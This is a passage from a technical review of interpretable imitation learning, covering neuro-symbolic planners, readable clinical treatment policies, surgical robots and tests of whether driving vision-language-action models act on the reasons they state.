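The simulator supplies the exact position, type and colour of every object, so the system learns which relations to represent as symbols but not how to recognise them in a camera image.

### Five demonstrations and a graph

The method in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer demonstrations, as few as five per skill. A person labels each demonstration with a word such as "move" and compares pictures to decide whether two situations are the same. The labels and matches form a graph in which points are situations and arrows are actions. A solver then searches for the simplest set of symbols and rules that would produce the same graph.

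With these rules and cloned controllers, a simulated arm solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three systems without a symbolic planner failed completely, even with 500 demonstrations of the whole task. The system with the planner had some success with up to seven discs and five pegs after demonstrations with only three discs and three pegs. In a simple stacking task, five demonstrations gave almost 100 per cent success, while a simulated forklift with awkward steering needed 30. Five demonstrations gave limited results on the Tower of Hanoi until the team added corrections from an expert.

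The number five is a better measure of the movement data than of the human effort. The solver assumes a complete, error-free graph, which has 27 situations for three discs and three pegs. In a kitchen task, finding the rules took about a day of computing. A hand-coded script produced the demonstrations, and the simulator again reported where every object was.

Rules that are simple by the solver's measure can also be hard for people to read. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver invented a symbol, p1, which means that one object is on another when it is applied to two different objects, and that nothing is on top of an object when it is applied to that object twice. Someone who knows the puzzle can work this out, and Lorang and colleagues print a translation for each task. The translated rules are easy to read, but the planner uses the original ones, which are correct but rather cryptic. A mistake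 in the translation would therefore give a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

### Learned rules for motorway driving

Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, apply rule learning to driving. They use inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover all the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones. Their vocabulary describes eight zones around the car, whether each contains a vehicle, and whether that vehicle is faster or slower. From about 1,024 labelled situations per rule, the program found ten rules, most of them in under a second. The rule for braking is

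brake ← a vehicle is in front, it is slower, and the distance is not safe.

They compared the rules with a neural network that had learned lane changes from more than 160,000 recorded moments on German motorways. Each system drove 50 test stretches of 2.1 kilometres in each direction, among recorded traffic.

| | Cloned network | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, network's training direction | 6 | 0 |
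| Collisions, opposite direction | 8 | 0 |
| Lane changes, network's training direction | 3 | 40 |
| Lane changes, opposite direction | 4 | 38 |

The rules look much safer than the network, but the two systems learned from different sources. The network copied recorded drivers, while the rules were learned from situations that Sharifi and Fallah labelled using their own knowledge of driving. The program therefore mostly recovered rules they already had in mind, which would also explain why every rule fitted its examples perfectly. The comparison shows that ten sensible rules can beat a small network on a motorway. It is weak evidence that the method can find out what a real driver was doing, especially as real drivers are inconsistent and Sharifi and Fallah concede that mislabelled examples cause trouble for the learning program.

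The rules do let a reader find gaps in their coverage quickly and without running the car, which none of the earlier methods allows. Three of the rules set the speed. One applies when no vehicle is in front, another when a vehicle is in front at a safe distance, and the braking rule when the vehicle in front is too close and slower. None of them covers a vehicle that is too close but equally fast or faster, as can happen when another driver cuts in. Sharifi and Fallah add further rules by hand to connect the learned ones, and these may close the gap.

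In later work, *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns logical rules from human driving in the NuPlan dataset and uses them to choose among paths proposed by another program. Each basic statement, such as "the car has stopped", gets a value from −1 (clearly false) to 1 (clearly true). "Always" takes the lowest value along the path and "eventually" takes the highest. For example, a rule might require a car approaching a stop sign to eventually stop. If "approaching a stop sign" has the value 0.8 and "eventually stopped" has −0.5, the rule's value is max(−0.8, −0.5) = −0.5, so the path breaks the rule. An engineer can trace this value back to the car's failure to stop.

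Every step of this calculation has a gradient, so training can adjust both the thresholds and the way the statements combine. The recordings contain only good driving, so a rule that accepts every path would fit them perfectly. Xiong and colleagues therefore add a penalty to keep the rules strict. In closed-loop simulation, the learned rules chose better paths than expert-written rules or a neural scorer did. People still designed the basic statements, and the method assumes that the positions of all other cars are known for the next four seconds. The rules explain why the car took one proposed path over the others, but not why the program proposed those paths.

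In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026), a language model takes over some of the rule-writing, suggesting three to six rules for every frame. A logic solver settles conflicts between them by ranking emergencies above precautions and precautions above efficiency. The result is one of nine actions, such as "yield", with one of six target speeds. On recorded drives, the planned paths had a collision rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent for a neural planner without the logic.

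People still set the vocabulary, the safety rules and the ranking, and a neural network supplies the facts about the road. An automatic check sends rules with errors or contradictions back to the language model, but a consistent rule can still be wrong. A neural network also draws the final path. It takes the decision as an extra input, and the decision adjusts the starting speed. The path is therefore likely to follow a decision to yield, but this isn't guaranteed. Comparing the decision with the path in each scene would show how often they agree.

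### Surgical robots, from logic to language

Surgery suits planning because an operation consists of named steps in a known order. *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (2020) presents a logic-based planner for a training exercise in which a two-armed surgical robot moves coloured rings onto pegs. People wrote rules for the conditions and effects of each action, and constraints that correspond to safety requirements in an operation. Sensor readings show whether some statements in the rules are true. The program then searches for the fastest plan that satisfies the rules instead of following a fixed sequence, and it determines whether the arms should work together.

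Rings and pegs have definite positions, but tissue stretches, bleeds and differs between patients. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SRT-H* that logic-based methods have difficulty with this, and replace the planner with a second neural network. Their robot performs the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal in 17 steps. The upper network takes recent images and outputs an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder", and the lower network turns the instruction and the camera images into movements.

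Both networks were trained by behaviour cloning. The upper one learned from recordings which instruction comes next, and the lower one learned how surgeons' hands moved under each instruction. According to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025), there were about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. Some start from a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and show how to recover. The upper network therefore also outputs a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines whether the lower network receives the correction or the normal instruction.

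People now supply labels instead of writing rules. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same procedure, divides about 20 hours of recordings into 17 named tasks. People still load the clips and change the tools, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news article about the system.

The robot completed all the steps on eight unseen gallbladders, outside the animals' bodies. Eight is a small sample. A system with a success rate of only 69 per cent would still complete eight in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The upper network matched the human labels for the next step 97 per cent of the time and for whether a correction was needed 95 per cent of the time, but it chose the labelled correction only 70 per cent of the time. Wrong corrections evidently did little harm, probably because the network is run again on new images every three seconds. *SutureBot* (2025) notes that these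 tasks need less dexterity than stitching. It reports that an earlier system with a language-based planner had a 50 per cent success rate at stitching, and only in simulation.

The instructions are easy to understand, but they explain less than a symbolic plan does. From "Place second clip on left tube", the surgeon learns what the robot is about to attempt, but not why it doesn't cut first. The upper network contains no rule about clips and cutting, so there is no condition to cite as the reason. It issues the instruction that is most likely given surgeons' recordings, and how it arrives at that instruction is as hidden as in any other behaviour-cloned network.

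The words are a good place to intervene, because a surgeon can replace an instruction and watch whether the movement changes. This test matters because the lower network also receives the images and, like the robots described in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, could learn to rely on them and ignore the words. *SRT-H* includes some evidence that the lower network responds to the words. In one video, the clip applier heads for both tubes at once, the upper network issues a correction, and the applier then clips only one.

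### A correct plan, badly carried out

In that video, the robot received the right instruction but made the wrong movement. Lorang and colleagues report the same pattern in their experiments, where every failure came from a controller that did not achieve its step's effect and none came from the planner. This is good news for planning, but it limits what the plan can explain. If all the failures happen inside the steps, a record of the steps shows where the robot failed but not why, and people must look for the cause in a neural network.

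Small errors also add up over a long plan. If each of 17 steps succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the robot could not recover from mistakes, it would finish only about 71 per cent of operations, even with a perfect plan.

A perception error is harder to notice than a clumsy movement. Suppose the perception module classifies the tube as clipped when the clip has closed beside it. Given that input, the planner correctly concludes that the robot may change tools and cut. The recorded explanation, "the tube was clipped, so the robot cut it", accurately describes the planner's reasoning, even though the tube was not clipped. Lorang and colleagues train a separate function to decide when each part of a skill is finished, so the end condition in their system is also a learned estimate that can be wrong.

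An investigator is still better off with a symbolic plan than with an ordinary clone, because the plan's record contains a timestamped statement, "the tube is clipped", that anyone can check against the video. Engineers can also test the perception module on thousands of labelled images before the robot operates, which they can't do for a symbol that nobody has defined.

A plan can fail even when every step succeeds. In *Explainable and Interpretable Decision-Making for Robotic Tasks*, Diehl (2022) studies a robot that stacks cubes. A cube placed slightly off-centre still counts as "stacked", but it can make the tower fall two cubes later. Because the symbol doesn't record this difference, Diehl adds a causal model, learned from simulated trials, that predicts success from measurements such as the offset between the cubes. After a failure, the program searches for the nearest situation in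 which the model predicts success and reports how the real one differed, for example that the upper cube was too high and too far to the right. Models learned in simulation also worked on real robots without retraining, but they need a lot of data, and a surgical version would need a simulator in which tissue slips and tears as it does in a patient.

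## Can a policy be cloned in a form people can read?

In the planning systems, people can read the list of steps, but a neural network still carries out each one. A more radical option is to clone the expert with a model simple enough for people to follow the whole calculation, so that no separate explanation is needed.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models should be the normal choice in medicine and criminal justice. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it everywhere, or the explanation could replace the model. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which. A readable model also makes it easier to allow for information missing from the database. For example, a doctor who notices that a patient's skin looks grey can see that a short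 rule ignores skin colour, and adjust for it. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well.

This makes accuracy the main point of dispute. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure). When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, and readable models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. She concedes that readable models take more effort and computing power to build, and that readability is harder to define for images.

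The best reply concerns decisions that depend on a long history. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contextualized Policy Recovery* that doctors' decisions can change drastically with the context, so a single rule for every context has to be too large to read. They compared policies that predict whether doctors in intensive care will prescribe an antibiotic. Earlier readable policies had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, while opaque recurrent networks reached 0.83 or 0.84. If a policy had to predict that much worse to be readable, few hospitals should accept it.

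### A network with a graph inside

Zhao and colleagues' own proposal, CAIL, is a compromise that keeps the neural network but sends most of the information through a graph people can inspect. For the sepsis patients, the graph has 22 nodes, one for each of the eight symptoms and 14 drugs. An arrow from severe liver disease to vancomycin means that the network can use liver disease when it predicts vancomycin. A matrix G stores the graph, where Gⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from node j to node i.

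CAIL learns three of these matrices, called templates, which are meant to correspond to stages of the illness. They start with random numbers, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. One penalty grows with the total weight of the arrows, so arrows that contribute little shrink towards zero. A second penalty discourages loops:

H(G) = tr(exp(G ∘ G)) − n.

Here n is the number of nodes, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and tr sums the diagonal. The matrix exponential adds up all routes along the arrows, and its diagonal contains the routes that end where they began. If there are no loops, the diagonal sums to n, so the penalty is zero. Two nodes with arrows of weight 1 in both directions give a penalty of about 1.09, and removing either arrow brings it to zero.

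At each time step, another network processes the patient's symptoms so far and gives every template a score. CAIL divides the scores by 0.1 and applies softmax, which exaggerates the differences. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the weighted sum is close to the first template. Zhao and colleagues also sort the time steps into three clusters before training, based on symptoms and earlier drugs, and penalise the network for choosing templates that don't match the clusters.

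The chosen graph then controls which nodes exchange information. Each symptom starts with a vector that depends on its value, and each drug starts with a vector of zeros. Every node updates its vector by

hᵢ′ = σ([Σⱼ Gⱼᵢ mⱼᵢ, hᵢ] W),

where mⱼᵢ is a message computed from the vectors of nodes j and i, the square brackets join two vectors end to end, W contains learned weights and σ is a nonlinear function. If Gⱼᵢ is zero, node i receives nothing from node j. There are two rounds of messages, so liver disease can affect vancomycin directly or through one other node.

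Finally, a small network predicts each drug from that drug's vector and whether the patient received it at the previous step. CAIL also predicts the next value of each symptom, which provides an additional training signal for the graph.

The training adds an adversarial objective to plain behaviour cloning. The behaviour-cloning part trains the policy to give a high probability to the expert's actions. In the adversarial part, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, while the policy learns to make the two harder to distinguish.

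### What an arrow means

CAIL uses the definition of cause that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, in which x causes y if y can be predicted better with x than without it. By that definition, the brake lamp causes braking. The lamp does make the clone brake, because the clone follows it, but it doesn't make the driver brake. Zhao and colleagues are studying the clone and state that they are not trying to discover real-world causal relations. An arrow from liver disease to vancomycin is therefore no evidence about how sepsis works or whether vancomycin helps.

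The arrow also doesn't show whether liver disease makes vancomycin a more or less likely choice. Zhao and colleagues write that the disease would "encourage" the choice, but the arrow's weight only scales a message, and later layers determine the direction of the effect. In this respect the graph is no more informative than a saliency map.

A missing arrow seems more useful, since a symptom with no route to a drug can't affect it through the graph. But information can bypass the graph in two ways. The network that chooses the template processes all the symptoms, so body temperature could affect vancomycin by changing the template, even if no template has an arrow between them. The previous use of a drug also enters the calculation at the last step, after the graph.

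The second of these undermines one of the paper's medical findings. In the template for the most severe stage, Zhao and colleagues found arrows from drugs for mild sepsis to drugs for severe sepsis. They interpret these arrows as the effect of having already used the milder drugs, which fits the medical rule that doctors try those first. But in the paper's detailed equations, a drug's node starts out the same whether or not the patient has received the drug, and the only patient information it can pass on comes from the symptoms. The network that predicts vancomycin does receive a record of previous treatment, but only of vancomycin. CAIL, as described in those equations, therefore can't show whether a milder antibiotic given earlier led to the use of vancomycin. The interpretation could still be right if the program instead follows the paper's opening formula, which does feed earlier drugs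 into the graph.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true graph for sepsis patients, so Zhao and colleagues tested CAIL on simulated oscillators that influence one another's rhythm. They chose the connections and treated some oscillators as states and others as actions. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a real connection gets a higher weight than an absent one.

| Number of oscillators | CAIL, fixed graph | Best rival, fixed graph | CAIL, changing graph | Best rival, changing graph |
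|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

CAIL clearly beat the other methods at finding causal graphs. It had some advantage when the graph changed, because the simulation switched among three graphs and CAIL had three templates. Its results also depend on the number of message rounds. With ten oscillators and a fixed graph, it scored 0.98 with two rounds but only 0.59 with three. A hospital couldn't choose the number of rounds by checking the graph, because it has no true graph to compare with.

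Another problem is that the test compares CAIL's graph with the connections in the simulated world, when the graph is supposed to describe the policy. A network could predict the oscillators well by relying on the wrong connections, and a faithful graph would then show those. The paper does not report the more direct test of changing one symptom and checking whether the policy's output changes only for the drugs that symptom can reach through the graph.

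The graph lowers accuracy only slightly. On the sepsis data, CAIL's AUROC was 0.9317, compared with 0.9402 for the same design without a graph and 0.9311 for plain behaviour cloning. On a second group of 8,284 patients with several illnesses, the figures were 0.8774, 0.8793 and 0.8695, in the same order. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

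### The three complaints applied to CAIL

Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods as noisy, local or dependent on strong assumptions. Of these problems, CAIL best addresses locality, because its three templates cover all patients and the template weights show which one applies at a given moment.

It is harder to judge whether the graphs are noisy. Even without loops, 22 nodes allow up to 231 arrows in each template, and the published picture for patients shows only some of the nodes and the strongest arrows. The paper doesn't report whether retraining on the same patients would produce the same arrows. The arrows might change, because if two symptoms carry the same information, the penalty on arrows favours keeping only one of them, and which one could vary between runs.

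CAIL requires people to supply named variables and decide in advance that there are three stages. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on clusters made before training, and would like it to learn the stages itself. The ban on loops is also questionable. The arrows connect one time step to the next, so blood pressure could naturally affect later heart rate while heart rate affects later blood pressure, but a template can't contain both arrows. These assumptions are milder than the hand-written rules and perfect object recogniser that SDRL needs, but CAIL still relies on the kind of assumptions it was meant to remove.

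### Beliefs about the patient

INTERPOLE, the method that Hüyük and colleagues use to explain decisions about Alzheimer's disease, has no neural network. It assumes that the doctor has beliefs about the patient's condition and acts on them. A belief consists of three probabilities, for normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. After action a and test result z, the belief b changes to

b′(s′) ∝ O(z|a, s′) Σₛ b(s) T(s′|s, a),

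where T is how likely the doctor thinks the patient is to move from condition s to s′, and O is how likely the doctor thinks the result would be in condition s′. Each action has a reference point μₐ among the possible beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose point is closest:

π(a|b) ∝ exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²).

Suppose the belief is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the point for ordering a brain scan is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the point for not ordering one is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The squared distances are 0.08 and 0.32, so with η = 10 the probability of ordering the scan is 0.92.

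T and O describe what the doctor seems to believe, which may be wrong. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who trusted a test too much and declared patients healthy at about 90 per cent confidence. INTERPOLE recovered that threshold, but a method that first estimated the test's real accuracy put it at about 70 per cent.

On records of 1,737 real patients, INTERPOLE predicted scans with an AUROC of 0.60, and an opaque recurrent clone reached 0.61. The readable model therefore predicted almost as well as the opaque one, but neither was much better than guessing. INTERPOLE's poor predictions weaken the conclusions that Hüyük and colleagues draw from its fitted beliefs, such as that 19 per cent of scans may have been unnecessary.

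INTERPOLE seems able to represent doctors who stop ordering scans once they have diagnosed dementia. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *POETREE* that it can't, because the beliefs that lead to no scan would form two separate regions. But the possible beliefs form a triangle, and a single straight line can cut off the corner for mild impairment, leaving both healthy and diagnosed patients on the side without scans. INTERPOLE's fitted policy still missed this pattern. A more basic limit is that people have to name the conditions first, which is easier for dementia than for a patient with several illnesses.

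### Trees that remember

Pace and colleagues use decision trees instead, partly because many medical guidelines already take that form. An ordinary tree uses only data from the current visit, but theirs also passes a summary of the patient's history from one visit to the next. At each branch, the probability of going right is σ(w·x + b), where x contains the new observations and the summary, w and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a probability. These soft branches allow gradient descent to train the tree. Training starts with a single branch and adds another only if this improves predictions on patients set aside for checking.

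A branch that weighs every variable at once is hard to read, so Pace and colleagues display only the largest weight in each branch of the tree. People therefore see a simplified version of the trained policy, which can be unfaithful like any other approximation. The summary of the patient's history is also hard to read, because it is a list of unnamed numbers.

Five British clinicians rated the models out of ten for how well they could understand them. They gave 9.3 to an ordinary tree, 8.3 to the tree with a history and 0.3 to a recurrent network. At predicting antibiotics, the ordinary tree was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50, but the tree with a history did slightly better than the recurrent network, at 0.68 against 0.67.

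Matsson and colleagues keep ordinary trees but divide the decision in two. As mentioned earlier, the previous treatment dominated one side of their first tree for rheumatoid arthritis. They therefore trained one tree to predict whether the doctor changes the treatment and another to predict the new treatment. If p is the probability of a change, then

π(a|s) = 1 − p if a is the current drug, and p × q(a|s) otherwise.

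Here q is the second tree's output with the current drug removed and the other probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the second tree gives 0.5 to the current drug, 0.3 to drug C and 0.2 to drug D. Rescaling gives C 0.6 and D 0.4. If p, the probability of switching, is 0.1, the patient stays on the current drug with probability 0.9, moves to C with probability 0.06 and to D with probability 0.04. A reader can now see separately what makes doctors switch drugs and which drugs they switch to.

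Matsson and colleagues added a third tree to this design for the first prescription and report an AUROC of 94.9 per cent for 1,565 arthritis patients, compared with 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for a recurrent network. This fits Rudin's argument that understanding a model can help people to improve it. Splitting the policy into three trees didn't help with sepsis, where doctors adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs continuously. The three trees reached 86.8 per cent, the single tree 86.9 and the network 88.1.

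The trees can also combine many doctors' habits into one policy that always recommends the most common treatment for similar patients. Matsson and colleagues estimate that following this policy would lower average disease activity in arthritis compared with current practice. The estimate assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and its outcome.

### A new rule for every patient

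Deuschel and colleagues let an opaque network write a readable rule for each patient at each time step:

θₜ = g(earlier observations and actions), P(antibiotic) = σ(θₜ·xₜ).

The recurrent network g processes the history and outputs coefficients θₜ, which multiply today's measurements xₜ but don't depend on them. A doctor can therefore calculate exactly how the prediction would change if, say, today's white blood cell count were normal. A doctor can't do this with the contributions in RETAIN, the attention model for patient records, because its weights change when any part of the record changes.

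With seven measurements from 4,195 patients in intensive care, the method reached an AUROC of 0.82, close to the opaque networks' 0.83 and 0.84. The rules also make some medical sense. For example, a high level of creatinine lowers the probability that patients already on antibiotics will continue them. High creatinine can indicate kidney trouble, and antibiotics can harm the kidneys.

The weakness is that nobody can read g. The rules for later time steps fell into two clusters. More than 99 per cent of the rules in one cluster belonged to patients who had received an antibiotic at the previous step, and more than 99 per cent in the other belonged to patients who had not. The previous antibiotic decision, the most important influence on the next one, therefore acts through g, and Deuschel and colleagues found this only by plotting the rules afterwards. In a second version, which is slightly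 less accurate (0.79 to 0.80), every past value adds an exact amount to the prediction. But a network still sets the coefficients, so the same blood pressure can count differently for two patients.

### What readability costs in accuracy

The large gap that Deuschel and colleagues report between opaque networks and earlier readable policies is not a fair measure of how much performance is lost by making a policy readable. They took the recurrent tree's score of 0.68 from Pace and colleagues' paper, where an opaque recurrent network scored only 0.67. Deuschel and colleagues' own recurrent network scored 0.83, so the two teams evidently set up the task differently.

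Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*. They trained many kinds of model on the same data for four medical tasks and varied how much of the patient's history each model received. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Summary" means running totals of earlier measurements and treatments.

| Task | Tree, current measurements | Tree, previous treatment only | Tree, both plus summary | Recurrent tree | Recurrent network |
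|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drugs | 58.8 | 94.7 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| Sepsis treatment | 78.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 77.0 | 95.7 |
| Chronic lung disease | 74.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 96.5 |
| Alzheimer's scans | 53.9 | 53.8 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 68.0 |

An ordinary tree performs poorly when it receives only the current measurements. When it also receives the previous treatment and a summary of the history, it matches the network on two tasks and is about three points behind on the others. Most of the gap that seemed to come from making the policy readable therefore came from leaving out the history. This supports Rudin, although three points may matter in sepsis. The recurrent tree slightly beat a recurrent network in Pace and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no decisions, but it fell far behind the recurrent network on sepsis, which has 25 possible treatments.

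Another kind of model nearly closed the gap on sepsis, scoring 94.9. It compares each patient with typical patients from the data, so a similar case can serve as the explanation for a prediction. However, a recurrent network calculates the similarity. Matsson and colleagues count such models as interpretable and don't measure how interpretable each one is.

The second column of the table also shows that knowing only the previous treatment is enough for a high score on three tasks, since doctors usually continue what they have started. A policy can therefore score well while learning little about when to change treatment. In CAIL, the previous use of each drug bypasses the graph, so the graph may be missing the strongest influence on many of CAIL's predictions.

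Difficult decisions are harder to clone in a readable form. For visits where arthritis patients changed treatment, a nearly optimal tree needed about 30 leaves. A person can still follow one patient's path through it but would struggle to understand the whole tree, so it works better as a local explanation than as a global one. A simple linear model usually predicted the same new treatment as the recurrent network, but it tended to replace rare drug combinations with more common ones. These errors would mostly affect patients who need unusual treatment, and an average score would hardly show them.

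### Why tables are easier than camera images

All these medical methods start with variables that nurses, laboratories and machines have already measured and labelled. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) shows how much depends on such variables in a traffic simulation. The team trained decision trees to copy two hand-written controllers that set cars' acceleration. They built 308 candidate features from simple operations, such as finding the next vehicle ahead or subtracting one speed from another, and the training procedure chose among them. Even the smallest tree they evaluated predicted the controllers' actions with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

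Another tree used the distance, angle, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, which might seem sufficient to someone who doesn't know the task. This tree had no information about junctions and was less accurate, and the cars it controlled soon crashed or came to a standstill. Readable models therefore need the right variables as well as named ones, and choosing them takes knowledge of the task.

A decision tree given camera images could test whether a particular pixel is brighter than some value, but a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the image and wear any colour, so no short list of such tests would find one. A linear rule with a coefficient for every pixel has the same problem. A graph like CAIL's would also be too large to read, because an image of 200 by 100 pixels would need 20,000 nodes, one per pixel, and each template would have 20,000 × 20,000, or 400 million, entries.

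Engineers can use a detector to turn the image into a list of cars and pedestrians, then train a readable policy on the list. However, the detector is another opaque network, and its errors can lower the driving score, as they did for PlanT. Rudin suggests that models for complex data could reason from similar past cases, but a driving model would still need a way to determine which scenes are similar.

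Medicine has the same difficulty when evidence, such as a scan or the way a patient breathes, isn't already in a table. If a network turns such evidence into variables for a readable policy, people need to check that network as well.

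## Do driving models that state their reasons act on them?

Readable policies need a short list of named variables, which a camera image doesn't supply. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) for driving instead process the images with a large neural network and write a reason in ordinary language before they output a path. A typical reason is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". Any passenger would understand this, but the reason explains the path only if the path depends on it.

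### From the cameras to a sentence to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model from NVIDIA. A language model processes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a sentence. A second network, the decoder, then produces the path. It starts with random values for 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second, and refines them in ten rounds. In each round, it can use the language model's internal record of the images, the motion and the sentence.

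If s is the observation, r the reason and a the path, the model's probabilities are

π(r, a|s) = π(r|s) π(a|s, r).

The last term contains s as well as r, so the decoder can use the images directly and ignore the sentence. The same is true of the lower network in the surgical robot that receives its instructions in words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, reports that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

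Most of the driving-specific training is imitation. In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce recorded human driving. In the second, it learns to reproduce both a reason r and a path a by minimising −log π(r, a|s), which is the behaviour-cloning objective with the reason added to the action. A third stage uses reinforcement learning to reward good reasons (as graded by another AI model), good paths, and agreement between reason and path.

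Human annotators and the language model GPT-5, not the drivers, wrote the reasons afterwards from video. They took possible causes from the two seconds before a decision and used the next six seconds to see what the driver did. The reasons therefore can't cite events that had not happened yet, but they are still guesses about the driver's motive. A model that imitates them learns to write what an observer would say about a drive.

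NVIDIA nevertheless lists interpretability among the benefits, along with being able to check the plan against the reason while the car is moving. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that reasons should directly control the path, and reports up to 12 per cent better planning in difficult cases than a version that outputs only paths. This gain shows that training on reasons can improve driving, but not that the decoder uses the finished sentence, because learning to predict reasons may also improve how the network processes images.

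*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning text hardly changed planning scores, while removing the car's motion and navigation inputs lowered them a lot. The paper suggests that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But it compares separately trained models, so it can't establish whether a trained model's path depends on the reasoning it has just written.

### Fitting the road and fitting the path

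Suppose the clone that brakes for the dashboard lamp also learns to write "slowing for the pedestrian". The sentence fits the scene and the action, because the pedestrian is there and the car slows, but the lamp still causes the braking. An engineer could discover this only by changing the sentence, or by removing the pedestrian while keeping the lamp lit.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, took 150 reasons given by Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, and checked by hand how well each fitted the scene and the path. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. For example, one reason cited a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch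 can therefore be a useful warning even if the stated reason has no influence on the path.

Gabriel Manalu and colleagues report a larger comparison in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They selected scenes in which the model's stated reason required the car to go left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. AutoVLA, which writes its reason and its path as one sequence, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 66 of 74 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

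The result for Alpamayo 1.5 looks no better than chance, but the test probably exaggerates the problem because a car on a bend can end up far to the right of its original heading while moving left within its lane. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved that way. Within the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Bends matter less for AutoVLA, whose left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart. For Alpamayo 1.5, the 74 matches in 100 that Yu and colleagues found are probably a fairer estimate, although they include easy manoeuvres such as staying in lane.

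### Changing the reason and keeping the images

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the reason affects the path. They took the reason a model had written for a scene, edited it, put it back and let the model produce a new path from the same images and motion. They deleted the reason, replaced it with dots, swapped in a decision from another scene, negated the decision with a template, or had a language model rewrite it as a different decision. Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they used a paraphrase with the same meaning as a control:

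effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase.

The shift is the average distance between the new path and the one produced with the original reason. For comparison, the researchers also measured the shift when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for four models, including ORION, which condenses its answers to several questions about the scene into one vector for planning. The first two rows use 799 scenes from DriveLM, and the others use 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV.

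| Model | Deleted | Dots | Swapped | Negated | Rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

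AutoVLA and ORION depend more on the presence of text than on its meaning. On DriveLM, giving AutoVLA the decision from another scene moved its path only about a centimetre more than giving it a paraphrase did. Yet its paths nearly always went in the stated direction, so a match between words and path is poor evidence that the words steer the car. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left.

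Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to the meaning of its stated reason. The three edits that changed the decision moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, probably because the images and motion lead to much the same path without it. If so, the reason is a redundant input, like the lamp for the clone that brakes for either the lamp or the pedestrian.

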